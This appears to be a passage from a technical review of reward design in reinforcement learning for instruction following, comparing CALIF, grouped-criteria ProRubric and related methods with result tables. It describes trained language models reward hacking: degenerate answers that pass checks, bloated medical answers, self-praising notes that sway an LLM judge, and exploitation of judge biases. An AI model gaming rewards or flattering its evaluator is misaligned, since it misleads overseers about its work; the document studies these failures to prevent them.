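Choosing between constraint-level and instruction-level rewards doesn't solve this problem. The code prompt has only one constraint, so "config" earns a 1 from both the pass-rate and the all-pass reward. The shrinking answers in *LIFT* came from a reward that required every constraint to be satisfied. In both cases, the reward doesn't check whether the response does the task. Yamashita and colleagues avoided this problem in their MathIF experiment by counting the correct answer as one more requirement, but most requests have no single correct answer to check.

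### Putting the task back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model. A response that satisfies at least one constraint gains 1 point if its score from the reward model is above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. This recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. The two runs also differed in length and batch size, so these figures are a rough guide to the trade-off. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) instead adds a check that the response matches the user's intent, and tripwires that detect exploitation without affecting the reward.

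Yoon and colleagues wanted a correction that needed no second model. Their method, CALIF, uses the frozen copy of the starting model that GRPO already keeps to calculate how likely the response would be given the request without the constraints. A request to explain the code makes a real explanation fairly likely and "config" unlikely. Let $\ell$ be the response's average log probability per token under this calculation.

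Rewarding $\ell$ directly fails, because repetitive text is also highly predictable. CALIF therefore rewards a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full instruction and another to the request alone. The log probabilities of these two responses, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the limits. With $r$ as the pass-rate reward, and provided $\ell_0$ is not above $\ell_1$, the new reward is:

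$$R = \begin{cases} r & \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 \ \text{ if } r > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the building manager asks for exactly five numbers in the water announcement, and the limits are −1.6 and −1.2. A real announcement that meets the constraint and scores −1.4 earns 1.1. A bare list of five numbers that scores −5 earns 1. One sentence repeated twenty times might score −0.3, and it earns 0 even if it passes the check.

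Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If every response in a group meets all its constraints and none is above the upper limit, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, so it alone determines the advantages. With at most five constraints, violating one lowers the reward by at least 0.2, which is more than the bonus can offset.

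Across the five cases, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left response quality about the same (4.59 against 4.51). The table shows one model, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off, under several versions of the reward.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Pass rate | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
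| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| Pass rate plus a direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, responses became even shorter than with the plain pass rate. The direct bonus made them long and repetitive. Yoon and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. This brought quality back to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.0%, less than a point above the untrained model.

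CALIF also improves results on tests that cover the task as well as the constraints. On the single requests of AdvancedIF, it raised, for all five models, the share of responses that met every criterion, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. Training with the pass rate alone lowered that share for three models. Yoon and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times but don't mention repeating the training.

Training with CALIF or the preference reward model produced less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction on IFBench that training with the pass rate did. Much of the pass rate's gain may therefore have come from responses that met the constraints but answered the prompt less well. In Yoon and colleagues' runs with the pass rate, responses to prompts that went from failing to passing lost an average of 2.05 points of quality, compared with 0.28 with CALIF. However, these averages cover different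 prompts, and a second goal in the reward could also reduce the gain by slowing the learning of constraints.

### Letting easy criteria pay for important ones

A reward that covers the whole answer can still make answers worse if it adds up separate results. The clearest evidence comes from answering medical questions, which differs in important ways from following formatting constraints. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria more than halved its score on physicians' general criteria. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not get lost in the text.

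Before any training, the researchers tested whether the reward itself was the cause. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much the average reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
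| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model can delete the most important advice, mention one more item and come out ahead. The other two columns use rewards that require several criteria to hold together. If $W_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} r_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

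The reward equals the weighted pass rate when each group has one criterion, and the all-pass reward when a single group contains all the criteria. The researchers used two to five groups, so their reward lies between the constraint level and the instruction level. The "Grouped criteria" version keeps the original wording. ProRubric, their full method, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In both versions, the judge gives one verdict per group.

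Suppose a rubric for the water announcement has six equally weighted criteria: the day, the hours, the plumber, a tip about filling a jug, an apology and a contact. Response C gives only the day and the hours, so its pass-rate reward is 2/6, or 0.33. Response D leaves out the hours but gives the day and three of the four extras, so it earns 0.67. Now suppose the day and the hours form one group, the extras form another, and a group earns credit only if all its criteria are met. Response C still earns 0.33, but Response D earns 0. If Response D included all four extras, it would again earn 0.67 despite leaving out the hours, because the group scores are added together.

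The next table shows the medical results after training, as averages over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Physicians' general criteria | Criteria specific to each question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 33.7 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
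| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 ± 2.4 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and halving the length limit recovered almost none. The version with a single group, which is close to an all-pass reward, did as well as ProRubric on the physicians' criteria. But it scored lower on the specific criteria, and in about two-thirds of its response groups, every response got the same reward. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, so requiring every criterion in a group to hold may not be essential. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

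Mahmoud and colleagues explain similar results differently. They found that judges preferred the trained model when given a rubric but the untrained model when not. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, even though a strong judge had provided the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics left out important ways to fail. The gains they observed were mostly in completeness and in criteria for whether something is present, while correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. They describe this link as correlational.

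The medical runs support both explanations. The added criterion in the table requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised the score by 8.2 points with the weighted sum and by 6.3 points with ProRubric. The first gain was almost as large as the 8.9 points from grouping. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure. But all the trained versions in the table stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. With a strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model, ProRubric reached 53.6, but its score on the specific criteria rose by less than two points.

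These results may not carry over to ordinary instructions. On a separate set of general criteria, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Five formatting constraints also offer fewer chances to earn easy points than a list of 30 things a medical answer might mention. The two faults also had opposite effects on length, with responses becoming about a third as long when Qwen3-1.7B's training left out the task and almost four times as long when Qwen3-4B's summed medical criteria.

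### Responses that praise themselves

A weakness of all-pass rewards is that a response that violates one constraint earns 1 instead of 0 if it persuades the judge to overlook the violation. The model that He and colleagues trained with an all-pass reward learned to do this by praising its own work. In one example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model follows each joke with a bracketed note about the requirements it meets, assures the teacher that the set meets them all, then "revises" the jokes and repeats the notes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the common exploits in this kind of training.

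With the two criteria against cheating described earlier, which rule out long self-evaluations and unfinished endings, the model answered the teacher with only five jokes. He et al. write that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and don't report how often self-praise occurred with or without the criteria.

These criteria should work better with an all-pass reward than with a pass-rate reward. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, including these two. Under the pass-rate reward, a response loses 0.1 if the judge flags its self-praise. If the praise also leads the judge to overlook two violations, the response gains 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1. Under the all-pass reward, a response marked as unclean gets 0, regardless of the judge's other verdicts. This protection depends on the judge flagging self-praise even when the praise influences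 its other verdicts.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave each judge one of eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. A short training run can therefore show no exploitation even if the judge has a flaw that the model would exploit later.
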